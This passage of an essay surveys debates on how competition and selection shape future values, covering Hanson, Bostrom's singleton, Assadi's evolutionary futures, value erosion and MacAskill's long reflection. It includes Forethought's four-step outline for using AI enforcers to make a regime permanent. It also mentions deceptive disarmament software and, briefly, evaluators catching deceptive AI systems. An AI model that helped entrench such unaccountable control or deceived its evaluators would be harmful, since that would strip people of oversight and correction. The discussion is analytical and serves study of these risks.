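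Someone can also welcome strange successors and still object to their killing anyone alive today. Caplan, on Econlib (2016), quotes Hanson's ratings of several futures from 0 to 10. Hanson gave a 2 to a future in which humans never build any AI and eventually die out naturally, and a 5 to one that reaches an age of uploads. If biological humans went extinct a year after that, he would still give it 4.9. Caplan replied that Hanson would surely be horrified to see robots wipe out everyone he knows. Hanson was rating long-run outcomes, while Caplan was thinking about what would happen to particular people.

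According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, Hanson told an audience in 2024 that he was "scared" of cultural drift. He can apparently accept weird descendants, but not a culture so badly adapted that it leaves few of them.

### Changing one's mind and dying out

People can often explain why they gave up an old value. Aristotle defended slavery partly by claiming that some people lack the ability to deliberate. Evidence that slaves deliberate as well as their masters would have given him a reason, by his own standards, to change his mind. If he would have accepted that reason, he could have endorsed the end of slavery on reflection, though it would have seemed strange to him at first.

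Selection can change what a population values without anyone having a reason to change their mind. Suppose that 90% of people in each of two towns approve of duelling, and a century later only 10% do. In one town, people watched their friends die over trivial insults and decided that duelling was foolish. In the other, nobody changed their mind, but duellists died young and left few children. Both towns are better off. But if compassion had got people killed, the second town would have lost it in the same way, without anyone concluding that it was foolish.

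Teaching can bypass reasons too. Lewis describes a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. If the father believes this, he is passing on his own belief, like an old bird teaching a young one to fly. If he only finds it useful for his son to believe it, he is treating the boy as a poultry-keeper treats chickens. Lewis thought that without an objective moral law, all teaching about values would be of the second kind. Carlsmith objects that Lewis never seriously considers what to do if there is no such law. A father who doubts that the law exists can still offer his son reasons he accepts himself, and let the boy question them.

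The same distinction can apply to our successors. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values shift as they reflect. On this view, a successor's values may differ greatly from ours, as long as it reached them by reflection.

Yudkowsky also says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings with incomprehensible aims. But he thinks this will happen only if the galaxy inherits a great deal from human values, because losing even one of them could ruin everything. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might replay its best experience forever. Another might want the feeling of making discoveries but not care whether it made any. He thinks people who expect a wonderful alien future without that inheritance are relying on human tastes they haven't noticed.

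Yudkowsky goes too far in saying that a future without this inheritance would "contain almost nothing of worth". Human values evolved from ancestors that had none, so selection can produce creatures worth caring about even when it starts without any values, though nobody knows how often it would. He calls the origin of human values "morally miraculous", and he may be right that it was very unlikely.

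### How much reasons have mattered

The contrast between reasons and selection is less clear if competition also drove much of the moral change that people now approve of, as the historian Ian Morris argues it did in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*. Most people today think democracy and equality between the sexes are good, and that violence and great inequalities of wealth are bad, but most people in the ten thousand years before the nineteenth century thought the opposite. Morris attributes such changes mainly to how societies get their energy. Each source of energy limits which kinds of society can succeed, and each kind of society rewards different values. Fossil fuels happened to favour open, democratic societies. Morris concludes that as energy sources change again, the values we cherish most will very likely stop being useful.

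In a review of Ian Morris's *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, Pitetti (2017) reports an objection by the classicist Richard Seaford, who thought Morris had simply assumed, as a defender of modern capitalism might, that competition and efficiency drive all cultural change. The complaint is fair, since a value can spread in a society that uses coal without coal being the cause.

Schwitzgebel suggests a way to look for moral progress in history. Suppose each culture has a score between −1 and +1 on each of 26 values, such as racial equality or sexual purity. If values drift at random, cultures should leave any set of scores as easily as any other. If history tends towards moral truth, cultures that start far from the right scores should gradually move closer, and those that reach them should tend to stay. Researchers could check whether societies that adopt democracy or reject the worst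 kinds of racism usually stay that way. Schwitzgebel admits that this would be difficult to do well.

Even a clear result would not rule out Morris's explanation, because values that help a society compete would also attract cultures and hold them. Cases in which a moral change was expensive are better evidence. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and then spent decades suppressing other countries' slave trading. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that this cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income a year for sixty years. The campaigners who persuaded the public that the trade was wrong explain this much better than competitive advantage does. But Britain was rich and powerful enough to afford it, and a country struggling to survive might have heard the same arguments and done nothing.

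So reasons have probably influenced people's values, but most easily where competition was not too intense. If competition became as intense as Bostrom fears, people might still find good arguments for compassion but be unable to act on them without being outcompeted.

### When values erode

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition produced it and almost no one would have chosen it. Such a future may still be good, since nobody chose that apes should learn to talk. A tyrant, on the other hand, could choose a future that was horrible for everyone else. Competition between companies or political parties doesn't make a future evolutionary if people set up that competition for a purpose, and neither does a compromise that leaves everyone partly dissatisfied.

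Competition can also change the values of the people who choose. Assadi points out that if our descendants some day manage to end competition and decide for themselves what happens next, their decision will reflect any changes it has already made to their values.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, calls the harmful version of this "value erosion". Companies racing to build AI have an incentive to neglect safety if it slows them down. Dafoe extends this to anything people value that makes them less competitive, and suggests privacy and relative equality as possible examples from today's global economy. He fears that in the long run, countries, companies or AI systems with bad values could spread and make those values permanent.

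Assadi asks when this would count as an existential risk. Bostrom defines such a risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A pleasant future could therefore qualify if it fell far short of what was possible and no one could ever fix it. Assadi thinks this is plausible, because the best future might be many times better than a merely good one, and there is no reason to think that what competes best is always most valuable. The spread of farming wouldn't qualify, even though it made life worse for thousands of years, because it didn't permanently limit what people could achieve.

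Forethought's *Better Futures* gives an example of how much value could be lost even if humanity survives. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future, but would then achieve only 1% of the value it could have. On average, it would achieve 0.99% of the possible value. Making survival certain would raise this to 1%, while achieving everything possible after surviving would raise it to 99%, an improvement almost 10,000 times as large.

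The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody can estimate the real figure without choosing a standard. If competition reshaped our descendants' values to suit their world, they might say they had achieved everything worth having. Anyone who still thinks those values have eroded must be judging by a standard other than what our descendants want.

### Lives we can't imagine

Some critics doubt that we can judge such lives. Vaccari, in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, examines Bostrom's claim that it could be good for people to become posthuman, meaning far more capable than any human now alive. Vaccari argues that we can call one life better than another only if we can compare them, which requires posthumans to share enough of our values. But the philosopher David Roden suggests that their experience might be so unlike ours that we couldn't imagine it. If so, Vaccari writes, we have no reason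 to try to become like them, because "unknowns cannot be reasons". He thinks opponents of enhancement who predict a dreadful posthuman future make the same mistake.

This is a serious problem in the case of the strange minds, because we have only assumed that their lives are rich. In practice someone would have to find out, and might not be able to tell a rich life from an elaborate but joyless one. The problem is smaller for the contented copiers, since we know what they want and what they don't care about, and it hardly arises where nobody is conscious.

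Danaher is more hopeful about understanding other values. He thinks people can become "tourists" in unfamiliar moral outlooks, just as a historian can learn what it was like to believe that the Sun goes round the Earth without believing it herself. But the historian studies other humans, whose senses and emotions are much like her own, so her success is weak evidence that anyone could understand a mind that shared neither.

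### A future in which no one can benefit

People who disagree about the copiers and the strange minds mostly agree that a future in which no one can benefit from anything would be worse than one full of good lives, familiar or strange. On almost every view that ties value to welfare, the first future contains nothing good, however much its machines build or discover, because welfare has to belong to someone. This is true whether welfare consists of pleasure, getting what one wants, or having friends and knowledge.

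There are exceptions. Danaher mentions environmental philosophers who think parts of nature have value without being good for anyone, and they might find some value in a lifeless galaxy. Someone who expected future lives to contain more misery than joy might prefer that no one lived them. People who see no reason to create happy lives might not regret an empty future, as long as everyone now alive could live out a full life first.

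It is less clear which agents can benefit. Hedonists would say that an agent that feels nothing can't benefit, however many of its goals it achieves. Someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants might disagree, if such an agent really wants things. A chess program chooses moves that help it win, but hardly anyone thinks winning is good for it. An unfeeling mind that made plans for centuries and revised its own aims would be a harder case.

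## Could selection be steered?

People who disagree about which strange futures would be good can still want to prevent one in which nobody benefits from anything. Bostrom thinks they could prevent it, because no fundamental principle stops intelligent creatures from changing the course of their own evolution. But they would have to act together, or agents who put everything into copying themselves would take over. He thinks people could stop this either by keeping such agents from coming into existence or by changing conditions so that such agents no longer leave the most copies.

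### Keeping unwanted kinds from arising

Engineers could prevent most accidental changes. An upload could check several times that a copy matched the original before running it. Doctors could scan embryos for mutations, and cloning would avoid the reshuffling of genes in ordinary reproduction.

But new kinds of agent can also arise without copying errors. Two harmless modules may behave unexpectedly when someone connects them, and a child with a gentle temperament can still pick up a ruthless creed. Bostrom thinks ruling this out might require a completely static society that allowed no experiments, enhancement or reorganisation. He considers such a "fossilized world" undesirable in itself.

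Even a static society would fail if it started with the wrong members, and some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to make them disappear. Making them rarer would only delay the outcome. A type with a 1% advantage needs about 1,390 generations to reach half the population if it starts at one in a million, and about 2,080 if it starts at one in a billion. So Bostrom would use prevention only as a supplement, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

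### Changing what leaves the most copies

Bostrom rejects the complaint that steering evolution would mean helping the weak and unfit, because fitness depends on laws and customs as well as on the natural environment. A thief, for example, does better in a country without police.

Bostrom would prefer a government to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds rather than forbid minds to rent modules. A ban would be wasteful, because renting is often the most efficient way to get something done. With taxes and subsidies, minds would still rent modules where the gains were greatest. A government could also enforce property rights, restrict what unfeeling agents may own, and ban the most dangerous kinds. Bostrom would leave most other non-eudaemonic agents alone, since many would be useful, and act only against those that threatened to reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents.

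Suppose again that singers leave 1.9 copies each and non-singers 2.0, and that half the population sings. If the government takes resources worth 0.05 copies from each non-singer and divides them among the singers, everyone leaves 1.95 copies and the share of singers stays the same. The covariance between singing and fitness is now zero. If 90% of people sang, the government would have to take 0.09 from each non-singer, because fewer non-singers would be supporting more singers.

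Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that private spending by people who value eudaemonic lives would be enough to support them, though an economist might object that such spending makes a subsidy unnecessary.

Property may not be secure. The more productive agents would probably gain more from theft and lobbying than they lost to them. Even perfect enforcement of property rights would not protect what nobody owns yet, such as empty star systems, and the fastest copiers would reach those first.

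Values may also change. Eudaemonic agents might lose their interest in music or friendship as they acquire new abilities, or have offspring who never develop it. Bostrom suggests that "safety pacts" might help. Before altering her mind, an upload would give a trusted friend, or a copy of herself, the power to reverse any change she would not have approved of beforehand. These pacts protect only people who choose to sign them, and those who don't can change themselves faster.

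Finally, the survival of eudaemonic agents may be a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million people would each pay $100 to ensure that such agents still exist in the far future, and a fund could ensure it for $10 million. Everyone would gain if each person gave $10. But one person's $10 makes almost no difference to the fund, so each person is tempted to keep it, and the fund may never get started.

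### Why one country could not do it alone

A government that taxes non-singers to support singers can stop selection against singing within its borders. But its population grows by a factor of only 1.95 per round, while the population of a neighbouring country where nobody sings doubles. If the two populations start out equal, the neighbour's is ten times as large after about 91 rounds. Selection now acts on countries instead of individuals, and still works against singing. Bostrom adds that a government that foresaw this might abandon its subsidies long before any rival overtook it.

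Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control its own evolution, because it would have no outside competitors. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

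A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine. Bostrom would also count a much looser arrangement, in which every advanced culture came to accept the same basic values. A moral code that required its followers to favour one another might also qualify, because once enough people followed it, everyone else would gain by joining. A machine could enforce a few background rules and otherwise leave people alone, so that they hardly noticed it. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton of some kind, since people have gone from living in small bands to forming states and international alliances.

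He admits that eudaemonic agents might survive without first creating a singleton. Unlike plants, intelligent agents can form alliances when they compete for resources, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they would stay loyal forever. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain their way into the winning coalition, which would protect them permanently. But that coalition would itself be a singleton, and war would be a destructive and risky way to create one.

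A singleton that spread through space would have to keep distant colonies loyal. Bostrom proposes giving every colonist a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that all offspring must share this desire. Checks would improve with technology, so the chance of defection would approach zero, but it would have to do so quickly. If a lineage's chance of defecting were 1/2 in the first generation, 1/3 in the next, then 1/4 and so on, it would have a 1 in 1,001 chance of staying loyal for a thousand generations. If the chances were instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it would have about an even chance of staying loyal forever.

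### Coordination and defence

According to Assadi, three things could stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, and a strong advantage for defenders.

A world government could form by agreement or by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and Assadi notes that a similar leap could take a country from 15% to 95%. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the Earth will remain habitable.

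Separate powers can sometimes restrain themselves without a government above them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, were at risk of overfishing. They limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered places, spaced so that boats didn't interfere with each other. They drew lots for starting places and moved along by one each day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. Countries did something similar on a much larger scale when they agreed to limit CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

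Rival states find it harder to reach agreements when they can't commit to keeping them. Suppose two countries agree that the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war. The stronger country could accept 60% of the disputed land without fighting, but that land might then make it strong enough to demand the rest. Assadi mentions proposals that countries deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

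However, shared machines can contain hidden tricks. In 2015, entrants in a programming contest competed to write disarmament software that looked correct but would give false results during inspections. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling warheads that it had kept.

Treaties also can't restrain agents who value the race itself, like Shulman's Locusts. In a 2025 talk, Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require people to prevent anyone from creating such agents, or to stop them from becoming powerful. He calls such control "scary stuff", since whoever had that power could also use it against harmless newcomers.

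If defenders had a strong advantage, agreement would be unnecessary. Hunter-gatherers on the most isolated of the Andaman Islands could ignore the farmers who had taken over the mainland until ships could reach the islands. An equally safe country could subsidise singing for ever, however large its neighbours grew. This is an important exception to Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could control its own evolution. A safe country would still face selection among its own people, though.

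Space may provide this kind of safety. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) points out that an invasion fleet has to slow down when it reaches another galaxy, so it must carry its braking fuel all the way. If stopping each tonne of ship took nine tonnes of fuel, the attackers would have to launch ten tonnes for every tonne that arrived. Missiles don't need to stop, so this protects defenders less against an enemy who only wants to destroy. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that space favours defenders at about 80%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this.

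### How likely an evolutionary future is

Assadi uses these conditions to set a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future. The bound is the product of three probabilities: that there is no world government, that there is no strong coordination given no world government, and that defenders have no strong advantage given neither of these. He doesn't propose any figures, so those in the table are invented.

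| No world government | No strong coordination, given no world government | No strong defensive advantage, given neither | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8% |

A bound below 1% requires being very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold, or fairly confident about all three. Assadi aims to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility.

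The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions are absent. It may not be, because selection could stay too weak to determine much, or people could keep recreating what they value faster than selection removes it. If the chance without those conditions were only 50%, the first row would give 7.5%. The true chance could also be higher than the bound, because a world government might collapse or never use its power to restrain competition.

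The figures also leave out the chance that humanity goes extinct, or loses power to AI systems, before any of this happens. If that chance were 20%, the 15% would fall to 12%. An evolutionary future can also be good, so none of these figures is the chance of losing what people value.

### Decay without competitors

Hanson thinks that stopping evolution would do more harm than good. In *On Evolved Values*, he warns that a civilisation that tried to stop it might slowly rot while clinging to its old values. *What Makes Stuff Rot?* explains that living things age and die while life as a whole becomes more capable. Firms and empires also tend to decline, though human civilisation has kept advancing. Whole fields of competitors, in which new members replace old ones, seem to be the exceptions to decay.

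*Will World Government Rot?* describes how software decays. Programmers add features haphazardly, and parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Each change then becomes harder, until someone gives up and writes a new program from scratch. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, and industries with very few firms innovate less. Rivals can take customers from an ordinary firm that decays, but a world government would have no rivals, so it could decay for a very long time without anyone replacing it. Hanson leaves open whether simple global institutions with few connections between them could avoid this decay.

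This is a good reason not to suppress competition in general, but Bostrom doesn't propose that. A tax on rented modules would leave firms free to compete in every other way, and his singleton could allow experiments and intervene only if one turned out badly. Hanson's worry still applies to whoever sets the taxes, because a world tax office would have no competitors.

Hanson also argues that a world power would eventually meet aliens. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* puts this roughly a billion years away. Selection would then begin again among civilisations, and one that had grown slowly to protect music and friendship might be at a disadvantage. But a billion years is more than 3,000 times as long as our species has existed, so people who care how lives go during that time would have gained a great deal, even if nothing they protected lasted longer.

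### Tyranny and permanent mistakes

A bad world government could be much worse than a decaying one. Bostrom accepts that civilisation's whole future would depend on that one government. Today, if a country ruins its economy, its people can move abroad or copy a neighbour's reforms, and other states may overtake it. People under a singleton would have no outside world to learn from or escape to. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, since blocking all change is simpler than blocking only the changes that threaten the regime.

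Past tyrants eventually died. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a dominant power could use advanced AI to remove this limit:

1. Train an AI system to understand a constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. Give it control over the machines that do the work of soldiers and police.
3. Store copies of it in several places, so that no accident destroys them all.
4. Run an original copy from time to time, to check that later versions still have the same goals.

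Two countries could use the same method to make a treaty permanent. Such rulers might not need secret police either. If they could design the next generation's minds, they could create citizens who sincerely approved of them.

Bostrom replies that a singleton could be democratic and could deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, which would restore some of the protection that separate countries provide. This shows that a good singleton is possible, but people might not get one, because whoever took control of the world might not want safeguards. Bostrom doesn't claim that people should start building a singleton now, which he says is a separate question. Assadi thinks that encouraging coordination among several powers may be more promising than promoting a world government.

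### Selection inside a regime

Citizens of a world government would still compete with one another. Hanson pointed out that selection would favour those best at pleasing whoever controlled reproduction.

A subsidy meant to protect singing could eliminate it if people can collect the subsidy by faking. Suppose inspectors can't tell a singer from someone who plays a recording, and that singing reduces the number of copies a person leaves by 0.1, while playing a recording reduces it by only 0.02. When half the population sings and the subsidy is worth 0.05 copies, singers and taxed non-singers each leave 1.95 copies, while someone who plays a recording and collects the subsidy leaves 2.03. The fakers therefore spread, and real singing disappears. Inspectors could prevent this by catching and fining enough fakers, as evaluators might with deceptive AI systems.

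Citizens could also try to change the definition of singing, or become inspectors themselves. Bostrom expects a singleton to watch for internal threats and adjust its rules, with different taxes for different kinds of agent. This works as long as the people who adjust the rules still want what the founders wanted. But selection also favours people who are good at getting those jobs. Officials who never changed, such as Forethought's AI enforcers, would avoid this problem, but they would keep enforcing any mistake in the original constitution.

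### Knowing what to preserve

To subsidise conscious minds, a government would have to know which minds are conscious. If it used the wrong test, it might subsidise unfeeling modules for describing feelings they didn't have, and tax conscious minds that described their feelings badly. It would also have to predict how its policies would affect a population over thousands of generations. Assadi doubts that anyone can know distant consequences well enough to choose a future.

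The philosopher William MacAskill proposes that people wait before making any choice they can't undo. During what he calls the "long reflection", which might last many centuries, they would live in safety and debate what makes a society good. They would also have to limit competition, so that the most powerful ideology didn't settle the matter by force. MacAskill admits that this is paradoxical, because people would have to make some institutions permanent to keep worse ones from becoming permanent.

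Hanson replies in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that a power strong enough to organise such a debate might lock everyone into its own values. He expects values to converge much faster under central control than through competition. He also doubts that careful argument has changed values much so far. The risk of lock-in is the more serious objection, because argument might change values more during centuries of safety, even if it rarely has before.

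Some remedies require more knowledge of what is valuable than others. A world government that subsidises one way of life has to choose the right one. Several well-defended countries could each protect something different, so a mistake by one need not ruin the rest. They would still need to agree on how to deal with Locusts, and some might protect cruelty. People who are unsure what is worth keeping also have reason to prefer policies they can reverse, such as taxes, to a constitution that nobody can ever change.
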